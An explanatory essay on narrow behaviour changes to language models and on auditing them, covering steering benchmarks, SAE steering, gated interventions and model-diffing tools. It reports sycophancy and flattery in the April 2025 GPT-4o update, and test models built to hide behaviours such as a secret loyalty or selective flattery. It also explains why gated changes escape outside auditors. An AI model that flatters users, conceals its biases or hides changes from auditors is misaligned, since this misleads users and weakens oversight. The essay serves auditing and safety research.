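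The match with LoRA is weak evidence because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The study still shows that bad labels accounted for part of the SAEs' poor result, so a firm using a feature should check what the feature does before relying on its label.

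### SteerScope

*AxBench* measured side effects only through relevance and fluency. SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps AxBench's concepts and judging method but adds many more tests. It covers 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

There are 15 metrics. One is concept expression, the measure of efficacy. Three cover how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

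- the relevance and fluency of ordinary answers
- accuracy on MMLU, on SuperGLUE (language understanding) and on easy problems from MATH
- IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions
- TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias
- the success rate of jailbreak attempts, and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests

To combine them, Yang and colleagues count harm on every metric as a positive loss, divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the plain average:

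composite = (1/11) × Σ (loss on metric j) / (range of metric j)

A composite of 0.10 means the eleven metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their range. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can cancel harm. An intervention that cut successful jailbreaks by 20 points and raised needless refusals by 20 points would add nothing to the composite, although both changes would matter to a firm like the one in the example. The root-mean-square measure that Siu and colleagues used doesn't have this problem.

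Most of the steering methods ran at 14 strengths. Efficacy and side effects generally rose with strength. The most effective steering method overall was A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte developed to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. It works at every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. At the setting with the best overall score, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

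On both models, any steering method that was more effective than prompting also had a higher composite score. Methods that learn their vector by training on example answers generally did better than those that compute it directly from activations, such as the usual difference of averages.

A separate part of the study measures individual side effects on 50 concepts, with 20 English instructions for each. Every steering method is at its best overall setting. The table shows the gain in concept expression and the loss of relevance, both in points on the two-point scale.

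| | 2B gain | 2B relevance loss | 9B gain | 9B relevance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 and 15 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

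The prompts written for each concept did the least damage on both models, but they were not the most effective, so we can't tell from the table which method is best at equal efficacy. On the smaller model, A-PSR gained 0.36 points more than those prompts and lost 0.37 points more relevance. On the larger model, it gained 0.33 points more and lost only 0.16 points more relevance.

The difference of averages, the simplest kind of steering vector, does worse than the tailored prompt in every column. This is a much clearer result, and it matters because most engineers would build this kind of vector first.

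### How much the result depends on the prompt

The two prompting rows differ a lot. For the first, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a short instruction for each concept. The second used a single template that told the model to bring in the concept "even if it is not related to the question". On the larger model, the template was slightly more effective than A-PSR but reduced relevance two and a half times as much. A-PSR also reduced fluency a little, which the template did not. A developer who had tried only the template could reasonably have concluded that steering was better.

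Something similar may have made the trained methods look worse. LoRA, full fine-tuning and many of the steering methods learned from example answers written under instructions to include the concept even if the result wasn't fully coherent. Some of the lost relevance may therefore come from the models imitating these examples. LoRA might lose less relevance if it were trained on more careful examples.

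The choice of layer could also matter. The single-layer methods all acted at layer 20, about three quarters of the way up the smaller model but only halfway up the larger one. A-PSR acts at all layers and LoRA at four. Some of the single-layer methods might do better at a different layer.

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same prompts on which they reported its results, which inflates the steering methods' results. Prompting kept its position in the ranking even though it had no strength setting to tune.

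They also tested whether the result depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often no other method had both higher efficacy and a lower composite than the tailored prompt. This held in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger when the weights were drawn evenly from all possibilities, and in 89% and 92% when they fell mostly on a few metrics.

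These percentages are weaker evidence for the tailored prompt than they seem. The test shows that no other method beats the prompt on both effectiveness and side effects, but it doesn't show that the prompt beats the other methods. A very weak steering vector with almost no side effects would also pass, because any more effective method would have more side effects. A firm that needs a stronger effect than its prompt can produce may still have a reason to use steering.

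The average also matters less to a firm with one main concern. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side effect and found that the rankings only partly agreed. Needless refusals in particular had a weak or negative correlation with most of the other measures. The firm in the example cares most about needless refusals, so it shouldn't choose a method by its composite score.

The judge's scores are also fairly noisy. In an earlier check for *AxBench*, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. Each average covers hundreds of answers, so the scores are probably good enough to rank methods that are far apart, but I would not conclude much from a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

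### Other languages and smaller datasets

Yang and colleagues repeated the English instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the smaller model expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the side effects grew. Of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and 9 reduced fluency more. The loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points for the difference of averages, but only from 0.014 to 0.016 for the tailored prompt. Testing a steering vector only in English could therefore measure its efficacy accurately but greatly underestimate its side effects.

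The ranking also depends on how many examples a developer has. The full training set had 144 labelled answers per concept. With 24, LoRA raised the overall score on the larger model by 0.09, the difference of averages raised it by 0.21, A-PSR by 0.91, and the tailored prompt, which needs no examples, by 1.06. With the full training set, LoRA's gain was 0.69 in the English half of the language test. If the firm has only a couple of dozen legal questions to train on, it may choose the wrong method by relying on a comparison made with hundreds.

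At low strengths, some steering vectors raised the smaller model's MMLU score above its unsteered level. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of those vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. The gains probably occurred because the steered concept and the tested ability overlap in the model, rather than because small disturbances help in general.

### What these tests leave out

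In both benchmarks, every prompt is a target case. A method scores well if it makes the model mention baseball in an answer about tax, and the side effects are any other changes to that answer. The firm instead wants an assistant that behaves differently on 1% of prompts and stays the same on the rest.

A gate changes the arithmetic. Let p be the average damage that an always-on prompt does to out-of-scope answers, s the damage that a steering vector does when it is on, and F the gate's false-firing rate. The gated vector does an average damage of F × s, so it does less than the prompt when

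F < p / s

On the larger Gemma model, the tailored prompt reduced relevance by 0.04 points and A-PSR reduced it by 0.20. If those figures held for the firm's traffic, A-PSR behind a gate would do less damage than the tailored prompt as long as the gate misfired on fewer than about 19% of out-of-scope prompts. Even a mediocre gate can meet that threshold. If the gate misfired on 0.1% of them, the average loss from A-PSR would be 0.0002 points.

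The calculation is only a rough guide, because a conditional prompt should do less damage than one that demands a concept everywhere, and because a gate misfires on near misses, where the damage may be different. But it shows that ranking the methods when they are always on is of little use for comparing them behind a gate. With a good gate, all the methods have very little effect on ordinary answers, so the choice between them depends more on how well they handle the target case.

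Lee and colleagues tested CAST and showed how much a gate can reduce needless refusals, but they compared gated steering with ungated steering, not with a prompt. A 2024 case study came closer to the comparison the firm needs.

### Sieve

Benchify, a software company, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for bugs. The model kept using regular expressions (regexes), a compact notation for text patterns. Benchify had noticed that tests using ordinary string functions were much more likely to be free of false alarms, so it wanted the model to avoid regexes but otherwise write tests as before.

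According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers. The task's instructions were long and complicated, and changing the prompt to fix the regexes made the model misbehave in other ways.

Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a collaboration with the researcher Adam Karvonen, used SAE features that respond to regexes. The software compares several interventions:

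- constant SAE steering, which pushes against the feature all the time
- conditional SAE steering, which acts only when the feature is active, with one version that decides for each token and another for each input
- ordinary steering vectors
- directions from linear probes

The comparison runs each method over a range of strengths, with 200 generated answers per method, and measures MMLU performance separately. One of the models is Llama 3.1 8B, for which Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* provides sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. Training the SAEs took only about nine hours of GPU time.

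Tilde Research reports that the SAE methods were Pareto dominant, meaning that no rival offered a better trade-off between suppressing regexes and preserving everything else. That would reverse the result of *AxBench*, and the gate is a plausible reason. As one commenter on the case study pointed out, it isn't surprising that conditional steering did less damage than a prompt present for every answer. How well conditional steering works depends on how accurately the feature detects regexes.

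One strength of the design is that constant and conditional steering use the same features, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the gate. The comparison with prompting is much weaker because it rests mainly on the company's earlier attempts. The sample is also modest. If two methods each left regexes in about 10% of 200 answers, a difference of less than 6 percentage points between them could easily be chance.

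### Doubts about Sieve

Marks called the result a big milestone if true, since it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that someone had run into in practice. But two things surprised him, the first being that the probes did worse than the SAE features. Probes need good examples of the behaviour, and he thought collecting examples of regexes was more "tricky and annoying" than truly difficult. He gave about a 30% chance that the developers had just been unlucky with their probe data.

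He was also surprised that steering gave finer control than a prompt, because ordinary language can usually describe a behaviour precisely. He guessed that the problem would go away as larger models got better at following detailed instructions. That has only partly happened, since even recent models broke at least one rule in most of Eliav's essays with 40 rules. A company with a very long list of rules could still have Benchify's problem.

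Another objection was that the developers had left out a simple alternative called rejection sampling. A program can detect most regexes, so the company could check each answer, throw away any that contained one, and ask the model to try again. An answer that passes the first check is exactly what the unchanged model wrote, so on prompts where the model wouldn't have used a regex, the only side effects come from errors by the checker.

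The cost depends on how often the model fails. If a share r of answers breaks the rule, the average number of attempts is

1 / (1 − r)

If a model breaks a rule in 10% of its answers (r = 10%), rejection sampling needs 1.11 attempts on average to get an answer that follows it. With 20 such rules, each broken independently 10% of the time, it needs 1 / 0.9²⁰, or 8.2. Rejection sampling therefore takes little extra compute to suppress one habit, but a lot to suppress many. Marks guessed that the software would have to regenerate whole blocks of code, not just single lines.

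One of Sieve's developers agreed, because by the time a model writes a regex, its earlier lines have often committed it to that approach. He called rejection sampling a strong baseline that the team hadn't considered, and expected it to do well. He saw steering as more useful for behaviours that a program can't detect by matching text. Benchify had not put the steering system into production then, because it was working on other things.

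Someone else suggested a gated prompt, in which the software would check for regexes about every 100 tokens. If it found one, it would go back, insert a code comment telling the model not to use regexes, and let the model continue. The developers replied that this would be expensive and that the comment was hard to place well. They added that repeating the instruction just before the model began to write hadn't helped either, though they called this very circumstantial evidence. It also didn't test a gated prompt, because the repeated instruction was there from the start rather than added after a regex appeared.

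### Giving every method the same gate

The missing gated prompt could change the conclusion. In the earlier example, the firm's gate caught 90% of legal questions and misfired on 0.1% of other prompts, and its written rule made the assistant decline 22% of near misses. Suppose near misses make up 2% of out-of-scope traffic, and the firm also tries a refusal vector that makes the assistant decline 98% of legal questions and 90% of everything else. If all the gate's false firings are near misses, the results are:

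| | Legal questions declined | Wrongful refusals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, always on | 94% | 436 |
| Rule, gated | 85% | 22 |
| Vector, always on | 98% | 89,100 |
| Vector, gated | 88% | 89 |

The gated vector causes about a fifth as many wrongful refusals as the always-on rule, but this doesn't show that the vector is better, because the rule with the same gate causes only a quarter as many as the gated vector. The gated vector also declines slightly more legal questions, so the firm would still have to adjust the thresholds until the two were equally effective.

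The firm should add a version of rejection sampling to this comparison. Text matching can't find legal opinions, but a classifier could check each finished answer and replace any that contains one with a polite refusal. This doesn't change the model, and it would also catch legal opinions that the assistant gives when the user asked for something else. The firm would have to delay each answer until the classifier had checked it. A steering vector or an inserted rule would need to be clearly better than this method to justify the extra work.

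## Why a change to every answer is harder to audit

Whichever method the firm picks, somebody will later have to check what it did to real answers. The case for a gate is that it makes this audit much smaller:

1. An auditor can examine only a sample of the answers.
2. A change without a gate can alter any answer.
3. An exact gate alters no answer while it is closed.
4. An audit of a gated change therefore only has to establish when the gate fires and what the change does then. A log of the firings lists every answer the change affected.

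In the legal-opinion example, a gate that catches 90% of legal questions and misfires on 0.1% of other prompts fires 999 times a day. Suppose that each method damages ten answers a day, and that the auditor reads a random share f of the answers the change could have reached. The chance of missing all ten is about

(1 − f)¹⁰

which falls to 5% when f is 26%. The table shows how much reading that means.

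| Method | Answers the change can reach each day | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, fine-tuning or global steering | 100,000 | 25,900 |
| Gate that misfires on 2% of other prompts | 2,880 | 750 |
| Gate that misfires on 0.1% of other prompts | 999 | 260 |

This exaggerates the gate's advantage if the ungated change does more damage, because common damage is easy to find. With 1,000 damaged answers a day, the auditor would need to read only about 300 of the 100,000. The argument matters most for damage that is rare but serious.

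### Reading every answer

An LLM judge could read all 100,000 answers, so an auditor doesn't have to sample, but the judge will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside the ten real cases. For a gated change that fires on only 999 answers, the same judge would produce about ten false alarms, and a person could check them all in an hour or two.

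Running the original model on every prompt and comparing the answers wouldn't help much. An ungated change would alter at least the wording of most long answers, so the comparison wouldn't produce a short list of answers to review. Even reading all past traffic before release would cover only a sample of what users will ask later.

The judge also has to know what to look for, which was the main problem in the following case.

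### The April 2025 sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

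According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update passed review because offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

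The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the goblins, the behaviour changed in a way OpenAI had not thought to test.

This is good evidence that a change to every answer can pass a large set of tests. But the change was so widespread that it became obvious within days, while a rare change might have lasted for months. A gate would not have helped, because the argument for gating only applies when the wanted change is narrow, and OpenAI wanted to change the model's personality in every conversation.

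### Finding changes nobody listed

Pope and colleagues developed an automated way to look for differences without a list of behaviours. It compares an original model with a changed one in four steps:

1. Software sorts a large set of prompts into groups with related meanings, called contexts.
2. Both models answer the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each context, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference between the two models in plain words.
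4. Another language model gets this description and a single answer to a prompt that step 3 did not use. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 which of the two described models the answer fits better.

A proposed difference counts as validated if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of proposals. The AUC measures how well the ratings separate the models. It is the probability that they put a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Finally, a language model summarises recurring themes in the validated differences. Each proposal costs about $0.09 to generate and test, so checking 135 contexts costs about $12.

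Pope and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had made themselves. They gave a Gemini model an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and looked at 35 contexts unrelated to that persona. Almost every context produced a validated difference, with an average AUC of 0.94. A separate judge recognised the injected persona from the description in 65% of the contexts, and at least once in every run. This was a fairly easy test, because the instruction was present for every answer and the researchers had chosen personas that show up clearly in free text.

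They then examined three real interventions: training a Llama model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B with ROME, and making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from TruthfulQA, Persona (statements about personality and values) and BOLD (openings that can draw out stereotypes). The table shows the average number of validated differences over three runs.

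| Intervention | Persona (135 contexts) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The result for the ten facts is the most striking, because fact editing is supposed to be narrow. The edited model often changed the subject from the prompt's topic to politics in Belarus, Albania or the USSR. It also often described people as political figures from those countries when the original model had described them as entertainers. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of the drift. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. The yes-or-no personality questions mentioned earlier had not revealed these changes.

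The unlearning results show how much the method depends on the prompts. A tester who used only the Persona prompts would have found no side effects. On BOLD, the changed model left blanks, gave people the wrong roles and wrote vaguer answers, though these effects were mild (average AUC 0.59). The lack of side effects found on Persona suggests that the method does not readily produce false positives. The firm could check this by running the method on two copies of its unchanged model.

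A validated description may still be wrong in some details. It often combines several differences in one long sentence, and it passes validation if the combination helps tell the models apart. The firm should treat it as a lead and write a specific test for each part. Pope and colleagues also warn that their method can miss rare failures because it is based on typical answers.

### Comparing token scores and internal features

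An auditor with more access can look for changes that have not yet appeared in any answer. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Both versions of the model read the same ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages. At each position, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. The tokens that appear most often in these lists hint at what the model learned, even though the text is unrelated to it.

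They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal them. The list of tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and others that together related to at least a third of the biases. That is a good result for one unsupervised pass, but an auditor would have missed the rest. The choice of text also matters here, since a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the models were given Spanish or multilingual text.

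Diff Mining can also pick up accidental traces of training. In a model that had learned false facts about baking and Python comments, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, probably from the headings of the training documents.

Sparse model diffing compares activations instead. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained on two models at once. Each feature has one direction for the original model and one for the changed model, which makes it possible to estimate whether training strengthened or weakened the feature. A language model then describes the features that changed. The crosscoder was trained on about 200 million tokens of general text and none of the fine-tuning data.

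The method was meant to predict which subjects a model would get worse at. For three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, it predicted the affected MMLU categories with 92% to 98% accuracy. For a model trained on insecure code, its accuracy was also 92%, but it found only 63% of the affected subjects. In a separate test of harmful behaviours in that model, Kassem and colleagues report 100% precision, 68.2% accuracy and 68.2% recall. Those figures can only occur together if every item in the test was a real side effect, so flagging every item would have scored 100% on all three measures. The method is a promising way to choose what to test, but the results do not show how often it raises false alarms.

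Ordinary crosscoders are poor at detecting what narrow fine-tuning changed, because they are trained to reconstruct activations and a small change on a few prompts has little effect on the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved most of the features for differences between the models and added a penalty for predicting those differences badly. On ten fine-tuned models, they found features that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when used for steering.

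A fine-tuned model might also be able to describe how it has changed. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how compliance with 13 categories of harmful requests had shifted in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They also trained an add-on that makes a model report such shifts. The add-on worked to some extent on models and categories left out of its training, so it might serve as a quick first check before a full safety test.

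### AuditBench's side-effect checks

Researchers who build models for safety experiments need to know that they changed only what they meant to change. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI investigator then talked to the models and tried to identify each one's hidden behaviour.

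The researchers searched 11,060 of these conversations for odd, unintended behaviour. The only problem they could reproduce was that some models did not stop after their answer and also wrote the user's next message. This occurred in about 20% of the conversations, almost all of them with models trained by one method. The cause was that 11.2% of the training pairs for that method mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained, the rate for the worst model fell from 66.3% of answers to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

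They then tested three of the retrained models on four instruction-following benchmarks, where the models kept 95.4% of the original performance on average. Comparisons with the original model showed smaller problems, such as invented facts and tangential answers. The firm could copy this procedure, which combines an open search, repeated sampling to confirm each finding, a search for the cause, and a new test after the repair.

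### Rare triggers are harder to find from outside

A gate makes an audit easier for someone who has the log, but it can make the change harder to find for anyone who doesn't. Suppose that a share s of the answers in a context changed, and that the ratings in Pope and colleagues' method would separate changed from original answers with an AUC of A. If the other answers are the same as before, the AUC for the whole context is

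0.5 + s(A − 0.5)

The firm's gate fires on about 1% of prompts. Even if the changed answers were unmistakable (A = 1), an outsider comparing random traffic would get an AUC of 0.505. The weakest validated differences in the three case studies had an AUC of about 0.57, which would require a change in 14% of the answers even at A = 1. With the log, the firm could run the same comparison on the fired prompts alone, where every answer is changed (s = 1).

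A change behind an exact gate would be even harder to detect with Diff Mining. When the gate is closed, the logits are identical to the original model's, so unrelated text contains no trace of the change. Fine-tuning is easier to detect this way because it leaves small differences almost everywhere.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, show the contrast between broad and rare changes. They compared models on 1,000 WildChat prompts, using only the answers. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, they found the harmful advice and also a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found an undocumented rise in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. But when a Gemma model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, neither of their two methods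 detected this intended change, because few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption. Both methods did detect the side effects, which were shorter and less detailed answers.

The results from AuditBench are similar, with exceptions. When the investigator only chatted with the models, it reliably found behaviours that appear in many conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely discovered that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. With a tool that made the model write likely user messages, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. However, the investigator found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by chatting alone, although that behaviour also depends on the subject. A narrow trigger is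 easier to find if an investigator is likely to raise the subject anyway.

That tool worked because the behaviour was in the weights. If a gate and a steering vector ran in separate software, the tool would find no trace of them there. Outsiders who notice a change still can't tell what caused it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that the same difference could come from a new model, another system prompt, steering or altered sampling settings. An outside auditor therefore needs access to the gate and its log, or at least a description of what the gate is meant to detect.

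### What a firing log covers

Each time the gate fires, the firm should log the prompt, the answer, the gate's score, and the versions of the model, gate and steering vector. It should also store the scores of the other prompts, so that it can see how many were just below the threshold.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested a gated intervention meant to suppress memorised answers to mathematics problems. The gate fired on 61.7% of a set of suspicious problems but on none of the 130 problems in two newer benchmarks (30 in one, 100 in the other), where accuracy stayed exactly the same. The log of when the gate fired is enough to show that the intervention did not change those 130 answers. By the rule of three, though, the gate might still fire on up to about 2% of similar problems.

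Untouched answers dilute a damage rate just as they dilute a benchmark score. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a check for collateral damage covered 214 cases, but the intervention touched only 50 of them. The damage rate over all 214 is therefore less than a quarter of the rate among those 50. The paper reports both rates and warns against reading a pass as proof that deployment is safe.

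The firm can also check the gate separately from the change it triggers. *Human Interventions as Labels* describes agents that ask the user to clarify requests that are already clear. The gate fires when one classifier labels the request as clear and another detects that the model is about to ask a question. It fires on the same cases whichever steering vector it triggers, so a firm could replace the vector without auditing the gate again.

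On a small Qwen model, this gated vector cut the errors that a simulated supervisor caught from 65–72 to 0–9 per 200 tasks, and lost only 2 to 4 of about 93 useful questions. A system prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased the errors. Fine-tuning all layers on corrected examples removed 11 to 14 of about 100 useful questions, and nothing in the fine-tuned model would have shown which ones. But on the other four models, the same kind of fine-tuning passed every check in nine of ten runs, so it isn't always riskier.

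### What the log leaves out

The log doesn't list the 100 legal questions that the gate misses each day. They are among the 99,001 prompts on which the gate didn't fire, and an auditor would have to read about 2,900 of those at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. This is a serious gap in checking whether the intervention works, but it matters little for measuring side effects, because the assistant answers missed questions as it did before. System prompts and fine-tuning have the same gap, because they don't produce a list of missed questions either.

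A refusal stays in the conversation history, so a firing can also affect later answers, even when the gate is closed for them. The log should therefore also mark the answers that follow a firing in the same conversation. If three more messages follow each firing on average, the number of answers to check rises from 999 to about 4,000.

A graded gate applies a little of the change to nearly every prompt, so the log no longer provides a short list of prompts to check. The auditor could start with the prompts that received the most change. The firm could also set all gate values below a small cut-off to exactly zero, which would restore the guarantee that the change does not affect the answers to those prompts.

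Several gates are harder to audit together than separately. Suppose the firm adds nine more, each firing independently on 1% of the 100,000 prompts. At least one gate would fire on about 9,600 prompts a day, and two or more on about 430. The ten gates form 45 pairs, and each pair would fire together only about ten times a day, so the auditor would see few examples of any combination. With 100 such gates, at least one would fire on 63% of prompts, and most of the advantage over an ungated change would be gone. Gates can also trigger one another, because if one intervention changes the activations in an early layer, a gate that reads a later layer may respond to that change rather than to the user's request.

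### When the model changes

A gate that reads activations may become less accurate when the firm updates the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifts the direction in which a model represents a distinction, so a classifier trained on the old model makes more errors. Retraining the classifier on the new model's activations recovered most of the loss. The size of the loss depended on the update. For example, tuning a model on privacy did the most harm to classifiers that detect private information.

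Even a classifier that still ranks prompts correctly may need a new threshold after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that rankings survived updates, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate no longer produced that rate. If an update raised the firm's false-firing rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the gate would fire about 1,400 times a day instead of 999, and the firm would see the increase in its log. A drift that reduced firings would be easier to overlook, because the firm could attribute the drop to users asking fewer legal questions.

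The firm also needs a record of its own changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) argues for editing the instructions and software around a model instead of its weights, because a weight update does not divide into named changes that a reviewer can check one by one. A system prompt is easy to audit by that standard, even though it applies to every answer. But a reviewer can read a change without knowing its effects, as was the case with Anthropic's one-line brevity instruction for Claude Code.

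*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) also acknowledges that a complete record of a company's edits doesn't make the system's behaviour reproducible if another company hosts the model. During the study, Google replaced the model behind the name gemini-3.7-flash. Google documented the switch, but a customer who missed the notice would have kept relying on an audit of the old model.

The firm can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of labelled prompts, including near misses, and running them daily and after each known update. A gate that takes only the user's text as input, such as a separate classifier, would still open for the same prompts after an update to the main model, so the firm would only have to retest what the intervention does when the gate opens.
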